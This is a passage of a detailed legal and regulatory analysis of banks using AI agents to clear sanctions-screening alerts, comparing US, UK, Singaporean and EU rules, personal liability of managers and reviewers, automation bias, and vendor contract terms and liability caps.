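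Two other suggestions fit alert clearing. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For a screening agent, the rare event is a missed match, which barely affects overall accuracy. A bank may also adapt its validation to systems that change often, give varying answers or depend on models that someone else updates. The OCC thus recommends adapting for agents some of the principles that it and the other agencies had declined to apply to them in April.

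Like SR 26-2, the guide creates no enforceable standards. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess their own AI. Most large national banks will surely read it anyway, since it shows what their examiners may ask. The guide is written only for the OCC's examiners, so a bank that the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervises may get different questions about the same agent.

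### Should the agencies have left agents out?

The agencies' stated reason is that the technology is new and changes quickly. Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the agencies have signalled that definitive guidance is impractical at this speed, but adds that banks must still confront the risks. A rule about a particular type of agent could be out of date within months, and could do harm if it led banks to keep paying for checks that no longer made sense.

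The agencies had also seen guidance become a burden. RiskTemplate (2026) reports that Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said the old guidance had created a lot of uncertainty and made it harder for banks to innovate. It adds that validation teams were putting models that updated in real time through fixed annual reviews. Nichols speaks for the banks, which have an interest in lighter supervision, but the annual review is a fair example of a general principle that had become a ritual. If the agencies had included agents in April, some validators would probably have asked vendors for documents about the underlying language model that neither the vendor nor the bank could get.

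Critics say the agencies left the hardest part to the banks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, makes this complaint about agentic AI in particular. It cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, and gaps in standard insurance policies. The percentage is weak evidence, since hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. The insurance gaps matter more to a bank, because they could leave it to bear the whole cost of an agent's mistake.

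Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator argues that the policies could hinder oversight of growing AI risks. The request is mainly about cyber risks, but the argument applies to screening too. An examiner who notices that a bank never tests its agent can do the most good by raising the problem before a prohibited payment goes out. If the examiner must first find a violation or an unsafe practice, the criticism may come too late.

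The disagreement depends largely on whether general principles need to keep up with the technology. Much of SR 26-2 would apply to an agent unchanged. A bank can ask how much harm an agent could do, have independent people check it before launch, and keep checking it afterwards, whichever language model it uses. Harker (2026) similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely.

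Other parts of the rules would fit agents badly. The definition of a model requires "quantitative estimates", while an agent produces a decision and written reasons. The bank is supposed to understand the data used to develop a vendor's product, which is hardly possible for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Validation before first use soon loses its value if the developer can replace the model a month later.

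These are good reasons to adapt the principles but weaker reasons to leave agents out altogether. The OCC took less than seven months to write a general guide that deals with several of these problems, and it plans to revise the guide regularly. The agencies could have included a few similar paragraphs in SR 26-2, with the same warning that the text would change. In their favour, one agency can revise a guide for its own examiners more easily than three can revise joint guidance, and the exclusion probably did little damage in seven months. The exclusion will be harder to justify the longer banks use autonomous agents before the agencies issue the promised request for information.

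### Britain and Singapore

British guidance on models comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks. The PRA published five principles in May 2023 in a supervisory statement called SS1/23, and they took effect a year later. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the risk from a model with known weaknesses.

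The important difference for agents is the definition of a model in the PRA's first principle. It resembles the American definition of 2011, with its "mathematical theories", but the output can be qualitative as well as quantitative. A language model is a statistical system, and "clear this alert, because the birth dates differ" is a qualitative output. An agent that clears alerts therefore probably counts as a model in Britain, although the PRA wrote the definition before banks were buying such agents. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying the principles to complex rule-based methods that have a material effect on business decisions. An elaborate rule filter could therefore fall under part of SS1/23, while SR 26-2 leaves it out.

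The second principle, on governance, requires a firm to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework, but SR 26-2 does not. The fourth, on validation, would call for an independent check of the agent. None of the five principles specifically addresses how far an agent may act alone or when a person must be able to stop it, but the OCC's guide does.

Despite its broad definition of a model, SS1/23 applies only to banks and similar firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A British bank without that permission is not covered, even if it uses many AI agents.

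In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on managing AI risk rather than model risk. They would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and use of AI, and they expressly cover generative AI and AI agents. A firm would list its AI systems and judge how material each one is from its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The firm would then apply controls throughout each system's life, including human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management. Reliance is a useful addition to the American idea of materiality, because it separates an agent that drafts a recommendation from one whose decision nobody reviews.

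| Question | United States, SR 26-2 | Britain, SS1/23 | Singapore, 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an alert-clearing agent covered? | No | Probably, under the broad definition | Yes, by name |
| Is a statistical matcher covered? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it uses machine learning |
| Is a rule filter covered? | No | Partly, if it is complex and material | Probably not |
| Which firms does it concern? | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Those with approved capital models | All financial institutions |
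| What if a firm ignores it? | No criticism for that alone | The PRA expects firms to follow it | MAS can take it into account when it assesses the firm |

None of the three is a law with fixed penalties, and the difference in the last row may be smaller in practice, since American examiners can still ask a bank difficult questions. But if an international bank wanted to use one agent in New York, London and Singapore, its London office would probably have to validate the agent as a model. If MAS adopts the guidelines as proposed, the Singapore office would have to assess how much the bank relies on the agent. The New York office could decide that its own practices require neither step, even though a missed match is most likely to lead to a penalty there because of OFAC's strict liability.

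## Which people inside the firm can be held responsible?

If a bank's AI agent lets the payment to Abdurrahman Haddad through, OFAC can penalise the bank without proving that anyone was careless. Holding a person responsible usually requires proof of fault. A British regulator has to show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, American authorities look for wilful or reckless conduct by a compliance officer, and shareholders who sue a director must prove bad faith. In theory OFAC's strict liability covers employees too, but in the Apple, TradeStation and Interactive Brokers cases OFAC penalised only the firm. The same tests apply when the control is an AI agent, but the agent affects what each person can know and do.

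| Role | Main legal test | What an AI agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Senior manager (Britain) | Did the manager take reasonable steps to prevent the breach? | The steps are mostly testing, limits and supplier checks, not supervision of staff |
| Compliance officer (US) | Did the officer wilfully or recklessly let the programme fail? | One choice about data or thresholds affects every alert |
| Board member (Delaware) | Did the director fail to oversee the company in bad faith? | Backlogs and other familiar warning signs may disappear |
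| Alert reviewer | Britain: did the reviewer use due skill, care and diligence? US: was the violation wilful? | The reviewer approves far more decisions, with less time for each |

### Senior managers and "reasonable steps"

Britain has unusually detailed rules on the personal responsibility of bankers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and was a response to the financial crisis, as the PRA's *PS12/26* explains. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so that regulators know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

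To penalise a manager under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager didn't take the steps a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* calls the last of these an objective test, but also tells managers to expect to produce evidence of the steps they took. The burden of proof is formally on the regulator, but a manager who kept no records will find it hard to rebut the regulator's case.

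Two conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their business effectively and to make sure it complies with regulation. A third requires them to delegate only to "an appropriate person" and to oversee how that person does the job. An AI agent isn't a person, so the delegation rule fits it badly. A regulator would more likely rely on the control and compliance rules, which apply whether a human or a machine does the work.

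Linklaters' *Reasonable steps* quotes Mark Steward, then the FCA's head of enforcement, as saying that a manager's steps need to be most evident where a control is most likely to fail. For an agent that clears sanctions alerts, the likely weak points would include names with several spellings and the days after a vendor changes the model. A manager who had the bank test the agent on both would have a good defence even if it still missed a name such as Haddad. The vendor's figures on labour saved would not be enough on their own.

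It isn't always obvious which manager is responsible for an agent. Regulators have declined to create a dedicated senior role for AI, and Addleshaw Goddard points to the chief operations function, which usually covers technology. But a British bank's head of compliance and its money laundering reporting officer are also senior managers, and the agent does their departments' work. If the bank hasn't written down which of them can switch the agent off, each may assume another is monitoring it.

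### The fine on TSB's technology chief

The closest precedent for a manager who trusts an AI supplier is a case about an ordinary IT migration. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new IT platform over a weekend. Online, telephone and mobile banking began to fail almost immediately, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Five years later the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time, £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes the case as the first under the Senior Manager Conduct Rules.

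SABIS, TSB's sister company, had built the platform with help from its own suppliers. About two weeks before the move, it wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready, citing confirmations it had received or expected from those suppliers. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), these confirmations partly described what the suppliers intended or expected to happen, rather than work they had finished. Some tests were incomplete, and the suppliers' statements contained caveats.

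Abarca told the colleagues deciding on the move that SABIS was ready and that TSB could rely on SABIS's letter. He didn't attach the letter, and the board never received it. He had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically, or made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller launches ran into problems. The PRA did not consider it a defence that the suppliers' contracts met its outsourcing rules.

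A bank that buys an AI agent depends on a similar chain of suppliers. The vendor is in SABIS's position, and the developer of the language model is in the position of SABIS's suppliers. If the vendor says its agent is accurate because the developer's model does well on benchmarks, a manager who passes that on to the board without asking further questions is making Abarca's mistake. British firms rely so heavily on suppliers' assurances that, by this standard, many of their managers are at risk of being held responsible.

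The comparison is limited because Abarca ran the migration, knew about the earlier problems and was dealing with an obvious operational risk. A manager whose agent silently misses 5 payments a year may have had no such warnings, so a regulator would have to argue that a reasonable manager would have looked for them.

Such cases are also rare. The PRA's later action against Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, was only the third to succeed against a senior manager under the conduct rules since 2016, according to *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*. Most investigations into senior managers evidently don't end in a published penalty, since the FCA had 47 open in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*.

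### What the FCA has said about AI

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that British regulators weren't doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the guidance was to cover senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI and the level of assurance the FCA expects from them. The guidance on assurance matters more to a manager who knows the agent is their responsibility but doesn't know how much testing is enough.

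In its reply, published in April, the FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how existing rules apply to AI and to a review by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026)). The Mills Review, published in July, left the senior managers regime unchanged, though A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*).

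Mills describes five roles for people working with AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer (Grant Thornton's *Mills Review*). According to Curvestone, a software vendor, the review found that the senior managers regime works well for the first three. It works less well for approvers and observers, because it is harder to prove that a person has meaningful control. Alert-clearing agents mostly involve these last two roles. A reviewer who accepts or rejects the agent's proposals is an approver, and a manager who only watches an autonomous agent's statistics is an observer.

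The FCA published its guidance on 19 October, in time for the committee's deadline. It consists of examples of good and poor practice, and one of its three main subjects is governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA also warned about relying too much on AI providers (O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026)). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)).

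On 24 November the FCA added a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that their regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). That was already fairly clear. A figure for how many missed matches a reasonable manager may tolerate would be more useful, but the FCA prefers general principles and is unlikely to give one. Enforcement may provide the detail instead. Lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings in the use of AI it has found at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

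### Compliance officers

The United States has no equivalent of the British regime, but FinCEN can fine officers and employees, as well as firms, for wilful or reckless violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. The best-known case is against Thomas Haider, chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram until 2008. Fraudsters had used some of MoneyGram's outlets to collect money from their victims. FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider in December 2014 and sued to collect it.

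Haider argued that only the company could be liable for an inadequate programme. In January 2016 a federal judge in Minnesota disagreed and let the case continue. Haider settled in May 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. He accepted responsibility for failing to close outlets despite strong signs that they were taking part in the fraud. He had also organised the programme so that the fraud department's information about outlets generally didn't reach the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports.

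That last failing could easily happen with an AI agent. A human analyst may get missing information from a colleague, but an agent has only the data that the bank connects to it. If a compliance officer leaves out the fraud department's files, the agent will decide every alert without them.

In March 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank, $450,000 in a case about the bank's monitoring software. The bank had capped the number of alerts the software could produce, largely because it had too few people to investigate them. Its staff tested transactions just below the cut-off and found that many of them warranted a suspicious activity report, but the bank ended the tests instead of lowering the cut-off. FinCEN found that subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine about the caps and the staffing, and that he had failed to act properly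 on those warnings.

An agent that can read a million alerts removes the main reason to cap them. But people still have to investigate the cases it escalates, so a manager could create the same problem by adjusting the agent to escalate only as many as the team can handle. This would be harder to spot than a cap on alerts, since every alert would still get a decision and a file.

Since 2017, a New York regulation known as Part 504 has required banks and money transmitters supervised by the state's Department of Financial Services to maintain programmes for monitoring transactions and filtering out sanctioned ones. By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the programme complies, to the best of their knowledge, and that they have taken "all steps necessary" to confirm this. Firms must test the programme, including its matching logic and data, before and after launch.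 They must also set out which individuals decide what to do with monitoring alerts. An AI agent isn't an individual, so a bank that lets one close these alerts should still name a person who is responsible for its decisions.

The department's 2015 draft threatened criminal penalties for a false certificate, but the final version left them out. A wrong certificate can still contribute to a penalty on the firm. In 2022 the department fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million, partly because it had certified compliance while its transaction monitoring was inadequate. An officer who certifies compliance that depends on an AI agent, without knowing what share of true matches the agent misses, would be taking a similar risk.

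### Board members

Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failures of oversight. Such suits rarely succeed. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system of reporting and control or by consciously ignoring the one they had.

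The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about money laundering controls. AmSouth, a bank in Alabama, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors weren't liable, since the bank had a reasonable reporting system and the shareholders couldn't point to any warnings the board had ignored. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream killed three people, the court let a suit go ahead because the manufacturer's board had no system of its own for overseeing food safety, the company's central legal risk. Sanctions and money laundering would probably be as central for a bank. A 2023 decision about McDonald's held that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas.

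An AI agent could make these claims harder to win. Directors usually learn of compliance problems from backlogs, requests for more staff and critical audits. An agent removes the backlog, and the board's reports may show faster decisions at a lower cost. If the agent is missing listed people, the directors can honestly say that nobody warned them. A shareholder would have a better case if the board had approved an autonomous agent and never asked for reports on its errors, because the directors would have had no way to learn of the problem.

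In September 2024, the Justice Department added questions about AI to its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which prosecutors use when deciding how to treat a company. The additions may encourage boards to ask about the AI they use for compliance. Prosecutors now consider how a company checks that this AI is reliable, how it enforces accountability for it, and how quickly it can detect and correct bad decisions. They also ask what standard of human decision-making the company compares the AI with, which a bank would have difficulty answering if it had never measured its analysts' error rate. These questions don't create personal liability, but a bank that prepares the answers will have a record of who knew what.

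### Can a reviewer catch the agent's mistakes?

When an agent only recommends, the reviewer is the last person at the bank who can stop the payment. British conduct rules require nearly all bank staff to act with due skill, care and diligence, and FinCEN can in principle fine an ordinary employee for a wilful violation. One careless approval is unlikely to count as wilful, and regulators seldom pursue junior staff over honest mistakes. A reviewer who approves the payment to Haddad is more likely to lose their job than to be fined. Either penalty would be fair only if the reviewer had a reasonable chance of catching the error.

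Suppose an analyst has to approve or reject 400 proposals in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. At this speed, ten analysts working 250 days a year could review the example bank's million alerts. Each year the agent wrongly proposes clearing 5 alerts, so each analyst would see one of these errors about every two years, after opening some 200,000 files.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. The agent's wrong proposals would be about 2,000 times rarer than the tools were in the 1% case.

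A reviewer also sees a recommendation on the screen, which makes automation bias likely, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, and half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was error-free, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where the advice was wrong.

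Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

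How much work it takes to disagree with the AI also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect, and those sceptical of AI caught more errors. Many alert systems probably have the same flaw, since an analyst can approve a clearance with a click but has to write up an escalation.

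None of these experiments involved sanctions analysts, so their error rates can't be applied directly to a bank. Wrong advice was also far more common in the experiments than it would be from an agent, so participants had more chances to become suspicious than a bank's reviewers would.

Human review can work well if the AI directs reviewers' attention instead of proposing a decision. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system scored mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, with 44% fewer readings. The system also marked suspicious areas, but a radiologist still read every image. For a bank, the nearest equivalent is an agent that ranks alerts and leaves the decisions to analysts.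 This saves much less labour than an agent that clears the alerts itself.

### The moral crumple zone

The reviewer may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had only limited control over what the system did, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009. They suddenly had to handle a situation that automation had given them little chance to practice.

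Criminal law can punish the person overseeing an automated system without punishing the firm. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had repeatedly looked at a phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and its failure to guard against such inattention.

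At a bank, the record would make it easy to blame the reviewer. The file on Haddad would show the reviewer's name, the time and the approval, but probably not that the reviewer had 72 seconds to decide and had approved 300 similar proposals that day. The bank set the workload, so a fair investigation would start there. It would also examine whether reviewers could see the underlying evidence, and what happened to those who slowed down or disagreed too often.

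### Europe's human intervention rule

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require a person to be involved in some of these decisions. It applies to banks and most other firms it covers from 10 July 2027, and to football agents and professional football clubs from July 2029 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024).

Under the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), a firm may use automated processes and AI systems to make decisions, but certain ones need "meaningful human intervention" to make sure they are accurate and appropriate. They are decisions to:

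- take on, refuse or keep a customer
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody without a continuing relationship with the firm
- increase or reduce the checks on a customer

Customers may also obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a report of suspicious activity. The AI may use only the data the firm collects for its customer checks.

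Clearing an alert on an existing customer's payment isn't on this list. If the furniture importer banked in Germany, an agent could probably release the payment to Haddad without human review, although a person would have to be involved if Haddad wanted to open an account. Money-laundering alerts are less clear. When an agent closes one and the account stays open, a supervisor might call that a decision to keep the customer, while the bank would reply that it had made no decision about the relationship.

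The article doesn't define "meaningful" or set a minimum time. Its stated purpose should rule out approving hundreds of proposals unread, since that does little for accuracy. But a firm could satisfy the wording and still leave its reviewers unable to catch errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight they require. Green also warns that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. A European bank could avoid this by measuring how many planted errors its reviewers catch, but the article doesn't require this.

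### Does personal liability help?

Supporters of personal liability argue that a penalty on a bank falls on its shareholders, while the managers who saved money on testing may have collected their bonuses and left. A manager whose own money and career are at risk has a reason to ask awkward questions before approving an AI agent. In December 2025 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's data chief, said the regulator would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents (The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025)). The PRA writes that the regime is widely regarded as having made firms safer. The PRA is not a neutral judge of its own rules, but it also reports that the industry mostly wants to streamline the regime.

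Critics answer that personal liability may fall on the wrong people. A compliance officer can warn about an AI agent but often can't set the budget, choose the vendor or overrule the business. The New York City Bar Association has also argued that fear of liability discourages capable people from taking compliance jobs. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that in January legal experts urged the FCA to close gaps in its rules that could leave senior managers liable for AI failures. The British government also wants a lighter regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) sets out ways to reduce the burden on firms without lowering standards.

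The published cases give the critics only limited support. Abarca, Haider and LaFontaine all had real authority over what failed, and each had seen signs of trouble and could have done more. But there are too few cases to show how many people have avoided the job or how many managers have become more careful.

The objection is much stronger for reviewers. Liability can improve a decision only if the person making it can act differently, and an analyst with 72 seconds per alert can't take five minutes. The manager who set the quota can lower it, hire more people or stop the agent from clearing the riskiest names. If regulators want personal liability to prevent missed matches, they should direct it at that manager.

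## Can the firm pass liability to the vendor or the model's developer?

A bank cannot transfer its regulatory liability. If its AI agent clears a prohibited payment, OFAC can penalise the bank no matter who built the agent. The bank can then try to recover some of the money from the vendor, but standard contracts usually limit recovery to about a year's fees or rule it out. Recovering money from the developer is even harder, because the bank normally has no contract with it. People wrongly flagged by a screening system can sometimes sue the vendor directly, but American courts are still working out when.

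### The regulator's claim and the bank's claim

In an article on AI in financial crime compliance, Chartis Research and Silent Eight, which sells compliance agents, describe uncertainty over who is responsible when a system fails to flag a risky transaction. There is little uncertainty about civil sanctions penalties in the United States, because the bank is strictly liable regardless of its contract with the vendor.

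The contract matters afterwards, in a private dispute between the bank and the vendor. Strict liability let OFAC penalize the bank without proving fault, but the bank has to prove that the vendor broke a promise or was careless, and that this caused the loss.

OFAC could in theory also pursue the vendor, because IEEPA makes it unlawful to cause a violation as well as to commit one. OFAC has used this provision mainly against foreign companies whose dollar payments led American banks to breach sanctions. A vendor whose agent released the payment to Abdurrahman Haddad arguably caused a violation, but a penalty on the vendor wouldn't cancel the bank's.

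Blaming the software itself doesn't work either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal disagreed.

### What American supervisors expect of the contract

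The April 2026 American guidance on model risk leaves out AI agents, but the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) covers agents that a bank buys. It applies to nearly any business arrangement between a bank and an outside company, whatever the technology, and is directed at every bank the three agencies supervise, including small ones. Like the model risk guidance, it doesn't have the force of law.

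The agencies' central principle is that using an outside company does not reduce a bank's duty to obey the law, and they specifically mention laws on financial crime. They expect closer oversight of "critical activities", such as those that could expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier fails. Clearing sanctions alerts would surely qualify at a bank that gets a million of them a year.

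The agencies then list what a bank typically considers when it negotiates a contract. Several items suit an AI agent well:

- **Performance measures** should not reward the vendor for "processing volume or speed without regard for accuracy". A contract that measures only the labour an agent saves would do this.
- **Audit rights** should let the bank, or an independent party, examine the vendor and its relevant subcontractors.
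- **Notice of changes** should cover the vendor's subcontractors and any operational change that could affect the service. A new underlying model is an obvious example.
- **Liability limits** should be in proportion to the loss the bank might suffer, and the bank should check whether it is the one promising to protect the vendor from claims.
- **Insurance** should be enough to cover losses that the vendor might cause.

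The agencies recognise that a small bank may have little bargaining power. It can negotiate jointly with other banks, choose another vendor or do the work itself. If it signs anyway, it should understand which risks it is keeping. For example, if the vendor of an alert-clearing agent won't accept responsibility for the agent's decisions, the bank could limit the agent to making recommendations.

### What vendors actually promise

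The outcome of a dispute with the vendor depends mostly on four kinds of contract term. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that it will perform as described. A liability cap sets the most that the vendor can owe. An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses or claims, often without proof of carelessness. The fourth is audit rights, without which the bank may be unable to prove what went wrong.

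Suppliers of AI agents usually offer customers little contractual protection, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026). They often provide the software "as is", without promising that it is accurate or fit for its purpose. Their indemnities tend to cover only claims that the product infringes someone's intellectual property. Many contracts exclude indirect losses, which can include regulatory fines after an automated compliance failure, and cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid.

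The published terms of Unit21 (2025), a compliance vendor, follow this pattern closely. Unit21 sells AI agents for anti-money-laundering work that run on other companies' language models. Its terms, effective from July 2025, give no warranty about those models' accuracy, reliability, behaviour or performance. Under the same terms, "Vendor disclaims all liability arising from Customer's reliance on AI Agent outputs".

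Where the disclaimer does not exclude liability, Unit21 caps the total at what the customer paid for the agent in the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or intentional misconduct, and data breaches have a separate limit. Unit21 also accepts no liability for the model providers' acts when the providers follow their own standard terms.

Two other clauses matter even more for a bank that lets an agent work alone. The customer must review the agent's outputs before acting on them, and acknowledges that they are not meant to be the sole basis for compliance decisions without human validation. A bank that let the agent close alerts without human review would have trouble blaming Unit21 for a missed match, because it had agreed to check. Unit21 can also replace the underlying model at any time, and the customer is responsible for testing the agent after an update,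 so the bank carries the risk of a change it did not choose or control.

The *Terms of Service* of ClearAgent, a very small screening vendor, go further on fines by excluding liability for regulatory penalties. They also exclude liability for losses from relying on its screening results and cap all other liability at twelve months' fees. ClearAgent keeps audit records available for 90 days and makes customers responsible for exporting them in time to meet the Bank Secrecy Act's five-year retention requirement. A bank that kept the records for only five years would fall short of OFAC's ten-year requirement.

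Developers' standard terms are similar. OpenAI's November 2023 business terms capped its liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and its indemnity covered intellectual property claims. When a bank gets the model through other suppliers, the developer owes these obligations to the vendor or a cloud company, not to the bank.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for such terms. The bank decides which data the agent sees, which alerts it handles and whether anyone checks its work. A vendor with hundreds of customers also can't insure each of them against sanctions penalties for the price of a software subscription. Clifford Chance expects large or bespoke contracts to leave some room to negotiate broader indemnities, higher caps and access to the agent's logs. If a bank can win only one concession, the logs may be worth more than a higher cap, because the bank needs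 them for its self-disclosure to OFAC as well as for any claim against the vendor.

### Who bears a $1 million penalty

Suppose OFAC fines the example bank $1,000,000 for 5 payments of $150,000 each that its agent wrongly cleared in one year. This is the base penalty for an ordinary case that the bank did not disclose. The bank pays its vendor $200,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at that amount. Suppose the vendor has 100 such customers and spends a tenth of its revenue, $2,000,000 a year, on the developer's model, with a similar cap on the developer's liability.

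| What happens after the bank pays OFAC | Bank bears | Vendor bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's disclaimer holds | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The vendor breached a warranty, and the cap applies | $800,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| The vendor also recovers its whole payment from the developer | $800,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| All 100 banks make the same claim (amounts per bank) | $800,000 | $180,000 | $20,000 |
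| The vendor was grossly negligent, so no cap applies | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Under terms like Unit21's, the first row is the most likely result. The bank would get the second result only if the agent failed to meet a warranty, such as a promise to catch 98% of true matches in an agreed test, and the contract didn't exclude fines.

In the fourth row, many banks share one fault. The vendor could owe its 100 customers $20 million in total but recover no more than $2 million from the developer. The last row is less attractive than it looks, because if the vendor's gross negligence affected every customer equally, it would owe $100 million, five times its yearly revenue, and would probably go bankrupt before most of the banks received any money.

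These figures exclude the cost of investigation and repair, which can be as large as the penalty. Interactive Brokers spent more than $10 million on repairs, nearly as much as it paid OFAC. The same $200,000 cap would normally apply to these costs too.

A cap on total liability stays the same however long a fault lasts, while the penalties add up. After ten years, the base penalty for undisclosed payments would be $10 million, and the bank could recover at most 2% of it. It might also be too late to sue over the early payments. In New York, for example, a contract claim generally expires six years after the breach, while OFAC has ten years to act. An indemnity helps with the time limit because the right to repayment usually arises only when the bank suffers the loss.

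Some courts are also reluctant to let a firm recover a penalty from someone else. In *Safeway Stores v. Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket chain from recovering a competition penalty from its own directors and employees, because the law made the company itself responsible. A bank that broke sanctions law without fault would have a better case for recovery than one that OFAC had found reckless.

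### Suing the developer

Without a contract, the bank would have to sue the developer for negligence. Under the economic loss rule, many American states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, which include fines. Even where a court allowed the claim, the developer could argue that it sold a general-purpose model and that others decided to use it on sanctions alerts.

Governments have begun to test developers' responsibilities in other ways. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Even if California wins on every claim, that would not establish that a developer owes a bank a duty to ensure its model reads names accurately.

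### People on the wrong end of a false match

A bank that misses a listed person owes the government a penalty, but a false match harms the customer. For example, a car dealer's software might flag a buyer named Abd al-Rahim Haddad because his name resembles the listed director's. He may lose the car and have to explain to his family why a salesman called him a terrorist.

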